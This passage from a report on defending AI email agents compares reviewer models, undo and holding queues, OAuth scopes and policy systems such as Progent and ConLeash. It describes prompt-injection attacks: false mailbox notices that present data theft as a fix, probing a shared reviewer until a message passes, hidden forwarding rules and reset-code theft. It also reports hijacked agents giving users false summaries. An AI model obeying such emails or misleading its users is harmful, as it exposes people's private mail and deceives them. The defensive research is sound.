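Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on email. They tested several defences against their own attack, in which hostile messages imitate a technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox is full, and present the action the attacker wants as the fix. Without the false notice, the attack success rate fell from 73.54% to 23.13%.

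| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| Models that look for signs of an attack in the email | 69.58–71.04% |
| AlignmentCheck | 37.50% |
| Check of the mailbox's real state | 0% |

The detectors hardly helped, even though one looked specifically for unverified claims about the mailbox. It could identify such claims but could not check whether they were true.

AlignmentCheck is a reviewer model that reads the record of the agent's steps before an action runs and judges whether the agent is still working on the user's task. It prevented about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Wu and colleagues think it missed the rest because the false notice made the attacker's action appear relevant to the task. If the mailbox really were full, moving some messages might be sensible.

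Their own defence, EmailStateGuard, checks an email's claims against data from the mail service. For a claim that the mailbox is full, it looks up how much storage is in use and blocks the related action if the claim is false. It then checks whether the tool, the recipient and the number of messages affected suit the user's request, because a mailbox that really is full still doesn't justify sending private mail to a stranger. No attack succeeded in 480 trials.

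The researchers designed this defence for an attack they had invented, so the result of zero will not hold for every hostile email. A mail service can confirm how full a mailbox is, but it has no record of whether a department head approved a refund or a supplier changed its bank account. A developer would need a separate trusted source for each kind of claim, and for some claims the only such source is the user.

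### Can a reviewer replace the user?

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), Wang, Li and Tian argued that a second model cannot decide when to ask the user. They based this partly on a review of 21 deployed agent systems, none of which relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That evidence is already dated, since auto mode is now a default and Codex and Qwen Code have their own reviewers. Claude Code still asks the user after repeated blocks, however.

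Their other arguments do not depend on what companies sell. One is that a reviewer judges actions against the user's request, and requests are imprecise. Yang and colleagues' results support this, but they also suggest that users could solve much of the problem by stating their limits once instead of answering a question about every action. However, it is hard to get people to state their limits. When invited to set standing rules, most of Yan's participants chose "ask me first".

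Wang, Li and Tian also argue that only the user knows some of the necessary facts, such as the phone call with the new lawyer, and that no improvement in models will change this. This is their strongest argument, but it shows only that users have the information. In the experiments, they often failed to use it. Anthropic's testers needed no private knowledge to reject a clearly dangerous command, yet most allowed it.

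A reviewer that has less information than the user can therefore still catch more harmful actions. It does better when no private fact could plausibly make the action acceptable, as when an agent tries to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The decision about the contract depends on a private fact, so the agent has to ask. Wang, Li and Tian accept a similar division, in which models handle the clearly safe and clearly dangerous cases and people judge the rest.

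Their remaining objection is that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way. Withholding untrusted content from the reviewer works well for many coding actions, because the reviewer cannot follow instructions it never receives. The 15 models that Kodathala and colleagues tested as approvers also did well without that content, catching 98% of attacks from an accurate card and a clear statement of the user's task.

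Hiding the original email from the second model only partly protects the model from hostile text, because the proposed action contains text too. If a hostile message influences the wording of a reply, the model still has to read that wording to check it for private data. Hiding the email also keeps the model from seeing where a recipient's address came from. The program could give the model useful context without showing it the whole email by supplying a few facts from trusted records, such as whether the user has written to the address before.

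Every customer of a mail agent may have the same reviewer, so an attacker can open an account, try messages until one gets through, and then send that message to thousands of other customers. Even a well-protected reviewer has this weakness, which users do not share because different people overlook different things.

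## Drafts, delays and undo in place of prior approval

Approval requests and reviewer models both come before the action. A developer can instead let the agent act at once and give the user a way to correct the result later. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *GoEX*, arguing that people often find a result easier to judge than a proposal, just as tasting a cake is usually a better test than checking its recipe.

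Some mistakes in handling mail are easier to spot after the action than before it. A user who finds a bank's warning in the newsletter folder sees the mistake immediately, but might have approved a request to "move message 1,842 to Newsletters". A sent email is no easier to check than a proposed one, because the text is the same, and by then it is too late to stop it. In Patil and colleagues' running example, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. For irreversible actions, they recommend limiting the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read mail but not send it.

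### When undo can replace approval

Undo can replace prior approval if an inverse action exists, the user notices the mistake in time, and the effect has not left the mailbox. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a similar standard for exact restoration. It requires that the earlier state is fully recorded, that the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The standard classifies actions rather than the people who supervise them, so it leaves out whether the user notices the mistake, which is often the hardest condition to meet in a mailbox.

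In the cost rule, undo reduces the average loss from an unwanted action from *L* to *nr* + (1 − *n*)*L*, where *n* is the probability that the user notices the mistake in time and *r* is the number of minutes a repair takes. Suppose a repair takes one minute and the other example values stay the same. Without undo, the agent should skip asking only when a mistake would lose the user less than about 26 minutes. With undo, that limit rises to about 246 minutes if the user notices nine in ten mistakes in time, but only to about 50 if they notice half. These figures leave out the time the user spends checking.

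The table applies the three conditions to each mailbox action. The main time limits come from Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* and *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, and from Microsoft's help pages on recovering deleted mail and recalling sent mail.

| Action | Inverse action and its time limit | Will the user notice in time? | Does the effect leave the mailbox? | Can undo replace approval? |
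|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Remove the label; no limit | Usually | No | Yes |
| Archive | Move the message back; no limit | Only if they miss it | No | Yes, except for urgent mail and security warnings |
| Create a draft | Delete the draft; no limit | Yes, if they read it before sending | No | Yes |
| Discard a draft | None in Gmail | Too late | No | No |
| Move to trash | Gmail: 30 days. Outlook.com: 30 days, then 30 more in a recovery folder | Only if they miss it | No | Yes, with the same exceptions as archiving |
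| Delete permanently through the API | None for the user | Too late | No | No |
| Send, reply, forward | Gmail: 5 to 30 seconds. Outlook.com: 5 or 10 seconds | Rarely | Yes, when the delay ends | Only with a much longer delay |
| Create a forwarding filter | Delete the filter; no limit, but forwarded copies are gone | Often not | Yes | No |

### Drafts and holding periods

The simplest way to avoid approval requests for replies is to have the agent write drafts and let the user send them. Each draft appears in the thread beside the message it answers, and the user can edit it. If the user ignores it, the agent sends nothing. Because the user still has to read each draft and can develop approval fatigue, drafts give the same incomplete protection against manipulated text as approval requests, but with less interruption.

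The agent should also leave the user's own drafts alone. Gmail cannot recover a discarded draft, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, and Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* lists drafts among items that even a company's administrator cannot restore.

Unlike a draft, a message in a holding period goes out by itself unless the user stops it. If the user is away, it still goes out on schedule, whereas an unanswered approval request would block it. The length of the delay therefore matters a great deal. If a user checks the outbox once an hour, a message held for 30 seconds, Gmail's longest delay, has a one in 120 chance of still being there when the user looks.

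Some versions of Outlook allow longer delays. The Mac version can wait up to 120 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac*. Microsoft also says a rule in classic Outlook can hold all outgoing mail for up to 120 minutes. The limit in the new Outlook is ten seconds, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum. These delays are features of the mail programs, so they may not apply to mail an agent sends through the service's programming interface (API).

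A developer who builds a separate holding queue can avoid some of these problems. Even a two-hour delay is too short if an attacker's message arrives at 2 a.m. while the user is asleep, so the delay could start when the user next opens their mail. The agent should also be unable to change the queue or release messages from it. In the new Outlook, a scheduled message waits in the drafts folder, where anyone with access to the mailbox, including an agent, could presumably change it or send it early.

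A hold long enough to be useful delays every reply, so it suits a weekly report better than an answer to someone waiting outside a meeting room.

### Trash and a log of changes

An email agent using Gmail's API can remove a message with the trash command, which leaves the user 30 days to recover it, or with the delete command, which erases it immediately. Google's *Method*, the reference page for the delete command, advises developers to use trash instead.

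Microsoft's API also has a permanent delete command, which a program can use with the ordinary permission to read and change mail. The command moves the message to a folder that Outlook cannot open. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025) explains that the server then erases the message the next time it processes the mailbox, unless the company has placed a hold on it. A developer should therefore give the model only the trash command. As another safeguard, Patil and colleagues suggest saving a copy before deleting, though this creates a second store of private mail to protect.

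Moving a message to spam is also a kind of delayed deletion. Gmail and Outlook.com both erase spam after 30 days, and few people look through it carefully.

To make changes reversible, the program needs a log of each message's earlier folder, labels and read status. Ordinary code should write the log, for the same reason it should write the approval card. If the log also records which email prompted each action, a user who discovers one hostile message can reverse everything that followed from it.

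Undo should reverse only the agent's change rather than restore the whole mailbox to an earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring a saved copy erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. If an email agent archives a message and the user later labels it "urgent", undo should return the message to the inbox and keep the label.

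If a hostile email stays in the agent's context after the user has undone its effects, the agent may repeat the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a program can always roll back by cutting text, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts to guide the next one. A mail agent would need to keep the attacker's text out of that memory.

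### Where undo fails

Once a recipient has read an email, no later action can undo that. The closest thing to undoing a sent email is Microsoft's recall feature, which deletes the message from recipients' mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the feature works only within one organisation and cannot retrieve copies that a recipient has forwarded manually. By default, it can delete messages that recipients have already read.

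Recall could have helped in the invoice fraud of October 2026, because the message the agent forwarded would have stayed inside the company. A controller who noticed it could have recalled it before the payments staff acted on it. Recall would not have helped with a contract sent to a stranger.

Hiding a message is easy to undo, but the user has no reason to look for it. Being able to recover a message from the trash for thirty days is little use if it warned of a password change and the attacker needs only ten minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mailbox Rule Abuse Emerges as Stealthy Post-Compromise Threat* describes a payroll fraud in which attackers sent phishing emails from an employee's account and used mailbox rules to hide the replies and warnings. The program can prevent part of this by never letting the agent move security notices out of the inbox. Most people receive few of these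 notices, so this would take the user little time.

A forwarding rule keeps working until someone finds it, and deleting it does not recall the emails it has already forwarded. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, a phishing email sent on 24 July 2020 persuaded one of its employees to install a malicious add-in for Office 365. The add-in created a rule named "Anti Spam Rule", which forwarded messages containing words such as "bank", "payment" and "wire" to an outside address. SecurityWeek reported that the rule forwarded 513 emails, with about 28,000 records of personal information, before SANS discovered the attack on 6 August.

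Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account* describes two safeguards against such rules, but neither is strong enough to replace approval. Someone must click a verification link before forwarding starts, but Gmail sends the link to the new address, which an attacker would control. Gmail also displays a notice about the forwarding for only a week, and the SANS rule may have run for almost two weeks. Proofpoint found that forwarding rules remain active even after the password is changed. An agent should need prior approval to create a forwarding rule, if it can create one at all.

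### Research on rollback and staged execution

Few agent systems can undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that reverse effects outside the agent were even rarer.

Patil and colleagues' system stores pairs of actions and their inverses. A developer can write the pairs, or a language model can propose an inverse the first time the agent uses an action, and the system records whether the inverse worked. A mail agent has so few actions that a developer can write every inverse. The paper describes the design but reports no measurements.

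Later systems plan for failure across several steps. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS (2026) uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of the actions taken. Compensation is weaker than undo. An apology for a mistaken email may repair the relationship, but the recipient still has the information in that email.

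*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for compensation by staging the whole task. The agent's changes to files go into a temporary copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks all the steps together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards everything. Checking the steps together can reveal a problem that no single step shows, such as a routine notification that includes a password from a log the agent read earlier.

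Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, including office work and customer support. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test with files, discarding the staged changes took about four milliseconds. The researchers built the 45 tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. Staging also cannot cover a whole email conversation, because the agent has to send a message before it can receive a reply.

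Waghmare and Sufi tested whether sorting actions by reversibility reduces the number of approval requests. They applied different rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. Requiring approval for every change would have produced 1,895 requests. Their own rule, which exempted changes the user could fully reverse but was stricter about possible leaks, would have produced 1,904. One likely reason is that few changes are fully reversible. Only 31 of the 203 tools in their catalogue that change something met the standard. A mail agent spends much more of its time labelling and archiving, so the rule could save more requests there, but the recordings provide no evidence on this.

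The stricter treatment of leaks improved security. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 attacks. Their rule would have required user confirmation for that action in every case, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. It caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry private data. An email agent that opens links in messages has the same weakness, even though opening a link looks like reading.

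When the researchers assumed that the system saved a copy before certain file changes, 15 approval requests became unnecessary. Fourteen of these came from runs in which an attacker had injected instructions. The files could be restored exactly, but only if someone noticed that they had changed.

### One list or many requests

The rule of weighing the time a check takes against the loss it prevents also applies to a daily list of proposed changes. Suppose the agent proposes to archive 40 messages a day, one in 50 is a mistake, and each mistake would lose the user five minutes. The average loss is then four minutes a day. Forty separate requests at eight seconds each would take more than five minutes, which is more time than they could save. If the user can check each line of a list in two seconds, the whole list takes 80 seconds and is worthwhile as long as they catch more than a third of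 the mistakes.

The two seconds and the one-third of mistakes that people would catch at that speed are both assumptions. Yan's participants judged actions one at a time, and Anthropic's figures on rejected plans come from coding, so neither measures how well people review a list of changes to their mail. Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring how much time batch review adds. When a preset policy approved everything, Cordon made 45 approval requests across the 45 tasks, and the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 for an agent that never asked for approval. But no person read the requests, and the comparison didn't include an agent that asked at every step.

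The order of the list probably matters as much as its length. If the program groups 40 messages under "newsletters", a user may approve the group without opening it and miss a security warning among them. The program could first list messages that come from unfamiliar senders or mention a deadline or an account, and group only the kinds of mail that the user has archived many times before.

Listing changes before they happen keeps every message visible in the inbox until the user agrees. Listing them afterwards clears the inbox sooner, but relies on the user to read the list. Neither arrangement suits replies well, since a daily list could delay them by most of a day.

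A developer could compare the two methods by putting the planted errors described earlier in a daily list for some users and in single requests for others.

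## Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

Approval requests, reviewer models and undo all leave the agent able to take a harmful action and rely on someone or something to catch it. A developer can also remove that ability by limiting the agent's permissions. As Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not hold, however faulty its reasoning. But a mail agent needs some permissions to be useful, and those that mail services offer are much broader than most of its tasks require.

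### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs. The principle helps with accidents as much as attacks. A program with few permissions does less damage when it fails, and when a permission is misused, fewer programs could have caused it.

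Norm Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler was allowed to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file for its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

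A mail agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can read the user's mail and send messages from the user's address, which a stranger cannot do, and the mail service checks only the agent's token. Least privilege limits the harm a confused agent can do, but it doesn't remove the confusion. An attacker can still trick an agent that is allowed to send mail into sending a message the user didn't intend.

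### What an account owner grants

OAuth is the standard way to give a program access to an account without giving it the password. The program sends the user to the mail provider's login page with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token limited to those scopes.

Gmail's main scopes are as follows.

| Gmail scope | What it allows | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
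|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Read headers and labels, but not message bodies | Learn whom the user writes to |
| gmail.readonly | Read all mail and settings | Gather private mail and give the user false summaries |
| gmail.labels | Create, rename and delete labels, but not apply them | Delete the user's labels |
| gmail.insert | Place a message in the mailbox without sending it | Plant a forged message |
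| gmail.send | Send mail | Impersonate the user to anyone |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail | Impersonate the user and alter the user's own drafts |
| gmail.modify | Read, label, archive, trash, draft and send | Leak mail, impersonate the user and hide the evidence |
| gmail.settings.basic | Change settings such as filters | Create a filter that hides future warnings |
| gmail.settings.sharing | Manage forwarding addresses and delegates (company administrators only) | Give an outsider lasting access |
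| Full access | Everything in gmail.modify, plus permanent deletion | Destroy mail beyond recovery |

Gmail's scopes do not let a user set up an agent that can sort mail or write drafts but cannot send. A triage agent needs gmail.modify to label a message, because gmail.labels covers only the list of labels. But gmail.modify also lets the agent send mail to anyone. Drafting has the same problem, because gmail.compose also permits sending.

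Google also offers a narrower scope for add-ons, which run inside Gmail. This scope also combines drafting with sending, but it works only while the user is interacting with the add-on. It suits a "suggest a reply" button, but not an agent that sorts mail overnight.

Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Outlook mail, separates these permissions better.

| Microsoft Graph scope | What it allows | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
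|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadBasic | Read mail without bodies or attachments | Learn whom the user writes to |
| Mail.Read | Read all mail | Gather private mail and give the user false summaries |
| Mail.ReadWrite | Read, draft, move, categorise and delete, but not send | Hide or destroy mail |
| Mail.Send | Send mail as the user | Impersonate the user to anyone |
| MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Change settings, including inbox rules | Create a rule that forwards mail to an outsider |

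With Mail.ReadWrite alone, an Outlook agent can sort mail and prepare replies but cannot send them. A developer should not also grant it MailboxSettings.ReadWrite. That scope does not let the agent send mail directly, but it does let the agent create a forwarding rule, which would have much the same effect.

No scope in either table can limit the agent to certain recipients, one folder or a period of time. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of OAuth for agents, because a scope covers a kind of operation, such as sending, and not the particular recipient or object a task involves.

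Google's classification of scopes is also a poor guide to how much harm a program can do, because it seems to reflect more how much private data the program can see. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts gmail.readonly and even gmail.metadata in the strictest class, but not gmail.send. According to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, a program in the strictest class needs a security audit, whereas gmail.send requires only a check of the developer's brand.

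Developers also request more permissions than they need. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found an example in ChatGPT's Gmail connector. It was advertised as read-only, but its scopes allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and the extra ones included changing and deleting mail. Claude's Gmail connector requested access to only those 32.

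### Who writes the finer rules

Because the mail service's token grants such broad access, the developer has to keep it away from the agent, behind code that checks every call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what such code can control: which tools the agent can see, whether it can use a tool the current step doesn't need, what values go into the call, what data comes back, and what authority passes to a helper agent. Many developers only limit the list of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let a developer choose the tools but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a send tool can then email any address unless the developer adds a check.

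In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for these checks separately for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model sees only this request and the available tools, and writes a policy that allows a search for Alice's email and nothing else. Code then checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any that no rule allows.

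The agent finds an instruction in the to-do list to post a summary of recent mail to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. This requires more tools, so the model proposes a new policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions exactly, makes this comparison. Adding the Slack tool allows new calls, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the name, it can restrict the tool to the user's own account without approval, because this only narrows what the policy allows.

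If one of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, it may mislead the model into proposing a rule that allows this. The solver would classify the rule as an expansion and the program would ask for approval, so the agent can never gain a permission unnoticed. But whoever approves expansions still has to tell Alice's list from the attacker's email, because both are requests for more permissions made in the text of a message.

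On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and barely changed how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. On Agent Security Bench, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies for AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the AgentDojo policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

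MiniScope calculates the permissions a task needs instead of having a model judge them. The agent first submits a plan, which is a list of the calls it expects to make. For each scope *v*, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it does not. The program then chooses the scopes that

minimise Σ cost(*v*) *x*ᵥ

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. For a plan to read a thread and reply to it, gmail.readonly and gmail.send together are cheaper than gmail.modify. If the plan also applies a label, only gmail.modify or full access will do, and the agent gets the right to send whether or not it needs it.

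The user then refuses the chosen scopes or allows them once, for the session, or permanently. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a user asks for a reply about an event, and the incoming email contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent's new plan needs a broader scope, so the user receives a permission request that does not fit the task and can refuse it. But an attack that stays within the granted scopes, for instance by changing the recipient of a reply, triggers no permission request.

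Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success. Their system made tasks take 1–6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of the user's requests led to a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Counting operations is a crude measure of risk because listing labels counts as much as sending mail, although a developer can assign different weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. The "least" privilege may then depend on which risks the developer considers worse.

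Under mandatory access control, an idea from operating systems, an administrator fixes rules in advance, and the programs subject to those rules cannot change them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent. Each agent, tool and database has fixed security labels. SEAgent records how information moves between them and applies a policy that determines which paths to allow, block or refer to the user.

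No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and in separate tests agents completed about as many tasks with it as without. The design assumes that a trusted agent exceeds its task only when an attacker misleads it, so these results provide little evidence about whether SEAgent would stop an agent that does so without being attacked. It also suits some mail agents better than others. Requiring the user's approval whenever an agent sends mail after reading outside mail would protect an agent that mostly summarises, but a triage agent always reads a message before replying, so the user would have to approve every reply.

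ConLeash turns the user's approvals into a policy. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents it for agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. When an agent tries to email a financial report, for example, the user can approve that one message or choose a broader permission that still limits which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. Later calls within those limits run without asking the user again, and any call outside them triggers a new request. Users can also state absolute prohibitions in their own words. A language model translates each call into standard terms, such as where the data comes from and where it goes, and ordinary code makes the decision.

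In tests on 984 artificial sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had approved. In 50 recorded sessions from software developers, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, while Claude Code's auto mode caught 6. That comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers counted violations by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, whereas auto mode, as they point out, looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves.

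Sixteen people used ConLeash and an ordinary approval screen on a set of tasks. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary screen, but the ConLeash permissions had limits. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's calls, which therefore needed no new approval. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. These results measure what people chose and liked, not how many harmful actions they stopped.

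The four systems compare as follows.

| System | Who writes the policy | What it enforces | Result on attacks or excess actions | Result on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each task; people can add fixed rules | Allowed tools and values | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many tasks completed |
| MiniScope | A calculation from the agent's plan; the user approves | Scopes | Not measured | 1–6% more time |
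| SEAgent | A developer or administrator | Permitted paths between labelled tools and data | No attack succeeded | About as many tasks completed |
| ConLeash | The user, through approvals and prohibitions | Bounds on data, destination and effect | 99.4% of excess calls caught | 98.3% of harmless calls ran without a question |

### Progent against hostile email

Progent was much less effective against attacks written specifically for mail agents. When Wu and colleagues tested it against their false technical notices, it cut the attack success rate from 73.54% to 26.67%, the best result among the existing defences they tried. Like AlignmentCheck, Progent does not check whether the claim behind an action is true.

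Another reason may be that Progent does not protect against attacks on an agent's text, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. One of the attacker's four goals was to make the agent give the user false information, and the totals suggest that most of the attacks that succeeded despite Progent were of this kind. Without a defence, 95 false-information attacks succeeded. With Progent, 128 attacks of all kinds succeeded, and the total for each of the six models was only four to seven higher than its number of successful false-information attacks without a defence.

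If Progent stopped none of the false-information attacks, only 33 of the 360 attempts at the other three goals succeeded, or about 9%, compared with 72% without a defence. This is an inference, because Progent's results are broken down by model, not by goal. But it fits Progent's design, and it would mean that rules on tools work much better against harmful actions than the overall figure suggests.

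The undefended agents had few limits on their permissions. Of the 127 attacks that failed without a defence, only 7 failed because the agent lacked a necessary tool or permission.

### One policy worked through

Suppose a user wants an agent to read new mail, apply five labels, and reply only to people already in the thread. On Gmail, the agent's program needs the gmail.modify permission, which also lets it read all old mail, move the whole inbox to the trash, and write to anyone. Code between the agent and Gmail therefore has to enforce almost all of the user's limits.

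The rule for labels has to name the five labels and forbid the agent from removing any label. Gmail also treats the inbox, spam and trash as labels, and it archives a message by removing the inbox label, so a rule that allowed the agent to "change labels" would also let it hide mail.

The rule for replies has a bigger flaw, which is that an attacker who sends the user a message is already in the thread, and so is anyone the attacker copies in. In the invoice fraud of October 2026, the sender could have copied accounts payable, and the agent's reply to everyone would have made the user appear to endorse the invoice. A safer rule is to allow a reply only if the user has personally written to every recipient in that thread before. The program can check this in the sent folder, as long as it ignores mail the agent sent.

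| Action | Condition that the code checks |
|---|---|
| Read | The message is new, or belongs to the same thread as a new message |
| Label | The agent adds one of the five labels and removes none |
| Reply | The user has already written to every recipient in this thread; the reply has no attachments or hidden recipients |
| Anything else | Never allowed |

When a reply fails the check, the program can save it as a draft for the user to send. A conference organiser writing to the user for the first time would then wait for an answer until the user next looked at the drafts.

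This policy rules out much of what Wu and colleagues' attacks achieved. The agent cannot search old mail for secrets, send phishing messages to the user's contacts or delete anything. But an attacker who has exchanged even one message with the user, perhaps by posing as a customer, still has several options:

- The attacker can request a password reset at the user's online shop and email the agent at the same moment. Both messages are new, so the agent may read both. If the program puts them into the same context, the agent could copy the reset code into a reply to the attacker, and every check would pass.
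- The agent could agree to a price, confirm a meeting or say that the user has approved a payment. If coworkers are in the thread, they receive this from the user's real address.
- The agent could quote earlier parts of the thread that the attacker never received.
- The agent could label an urgent message "newsletters". The message would stay in the inbox, but the user might ignore it.
- The agent could give the user a false account of what a message says.

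The developer can prevent the password attack by giving the model one thread at a time and never showing it reset messages. Unwanted promises in a reply are harder to stop. As with standing permissions, the developer could limit automatic replies to templates and save any other reply as a draft.

An attacker who has taken over a coworker's mailbox also passes the recipient check, because the user has written to that address. The policy then limits the harm to what the agent can say in existing conversations.

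These limits can still reduce the number of approval requests. Suppose an unwanted email to a stranger would lose the user 100 minutes on average, and an unwanted reply to an existing correspondent 20. With the example values from the cost rule, the agent should ask before sending the first but not the second. If the code blocks emails to strangers and the remaining replies are low-risk, the agent can send those replies without interrupting the user.

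### Whose authority the agent uses, and for how long

An agent with an ordinary OAuth token acts as the user. Recipients see only the user's name, so they cannot tell that a program wrote the message. Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity, and the user can delegate particular rights to it. Microsoft Exchange, for example, can let an assistant send mail "on behalf of" a manager, with both names visible to the recipient.

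A separate identity also makes it easier to find out what the agent did and to remove its access without affecting anything else. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends that companies give agents managed identities with narrowly defined roles. It warns that a wrong setting can do more damage with an agent than with an ordinary program, because an agent may work across several systems in one task. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* describes a proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth with agent-specific credentials that have precise, auditable limits.

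Sharing one connection between agents or purposes removes these advantages. In a 2026 case reported by Business Insider, a personal finance agent posted its owner's balances to a company channel through a shared connection. Tracking balances did not require access to that channel, and the agent could not have posted there if it had held only its own connection to the financial data. Similarly, when several mail agents share one token, the agent that sorts newsletters has all the permissions of the one that answers clients.

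A permission can also outlast its purpose. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. An agent may rightly have permission to send a supplier daily updates during a project, but an attacker can use that permission if it remains after the project ends.

OAuth only partly limits how long an agent keeps its access. A Google access token usually lasts about an hour, but the program normally also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens for months or years. MiniScope discards permissions at the end of a session unless the user chose "always allow". That works for a chat, but a triage agent may run for weeks with no natural end to the session, so its developer has to set an expiry date. ConLeash's policy language cannot yet express a limit such as "allow for today".

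Short-lived permissions protect well against stolen tokens and agents the user has forgotten about, but poorly against prompt injection. A malicious email can sit in the mailbox until the next run, when the agent has its permissions. To stop such an attack, the agent must read the message without holding the permissions the attack would use.

Users can revoke an agent's access in their account settings, which stops it from obtaining new tokens. Neither revoking access nor uninstalling the agent removes filters it has created or retrieves mail it has sent. A user who suspects an attack should revoke access first, then check the filters, forwarding addresses and sent folder.

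### Are good policies too hard to write?

The main objection to these limits is that people write policies badly and cannot foresee everything an agent will legitimately need to do. Zhu and colleagues argue that writing correct rules takes expertise and that predefined rules are seldom complete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

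Having a model write the policy only partly solves this problem. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a plan and a list of which scopes allowed which operations, then asked for the smallest set of scopes sufficient for the plan. The three proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found it 70–83% of the time, and most of their errors granted too much access. The two open models found it 20–34% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but a model that writes a policy for an instruction like "answer anything routine" also has to guess what the user considers routine.

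Limits are easier to set for email agents than for most others. A mail agent has about ten tools, so a developer can write most of the rules once for all users. Only a few rules, such as who may receive a reply, depend on the person, and a program can often get the information for these from the sent folder or address book. People also seem able to state simple limits when they have a reason to. In the ConLeash study, the 16 participants wrote 48 prohibitions, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else, and the system enforced 45 of them correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

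A system may fail to enforce even a clear rule if its policy language cannot express a distinction the rule depends on. ConLeash missed violations of a rule against adding outside guests to calendar events because its policy language could not distinguish internal from external addresses. In the benchmark, it blocked every violation in only 86% of the sequences that broke a prohibition using one service, and in 74% of those using several.

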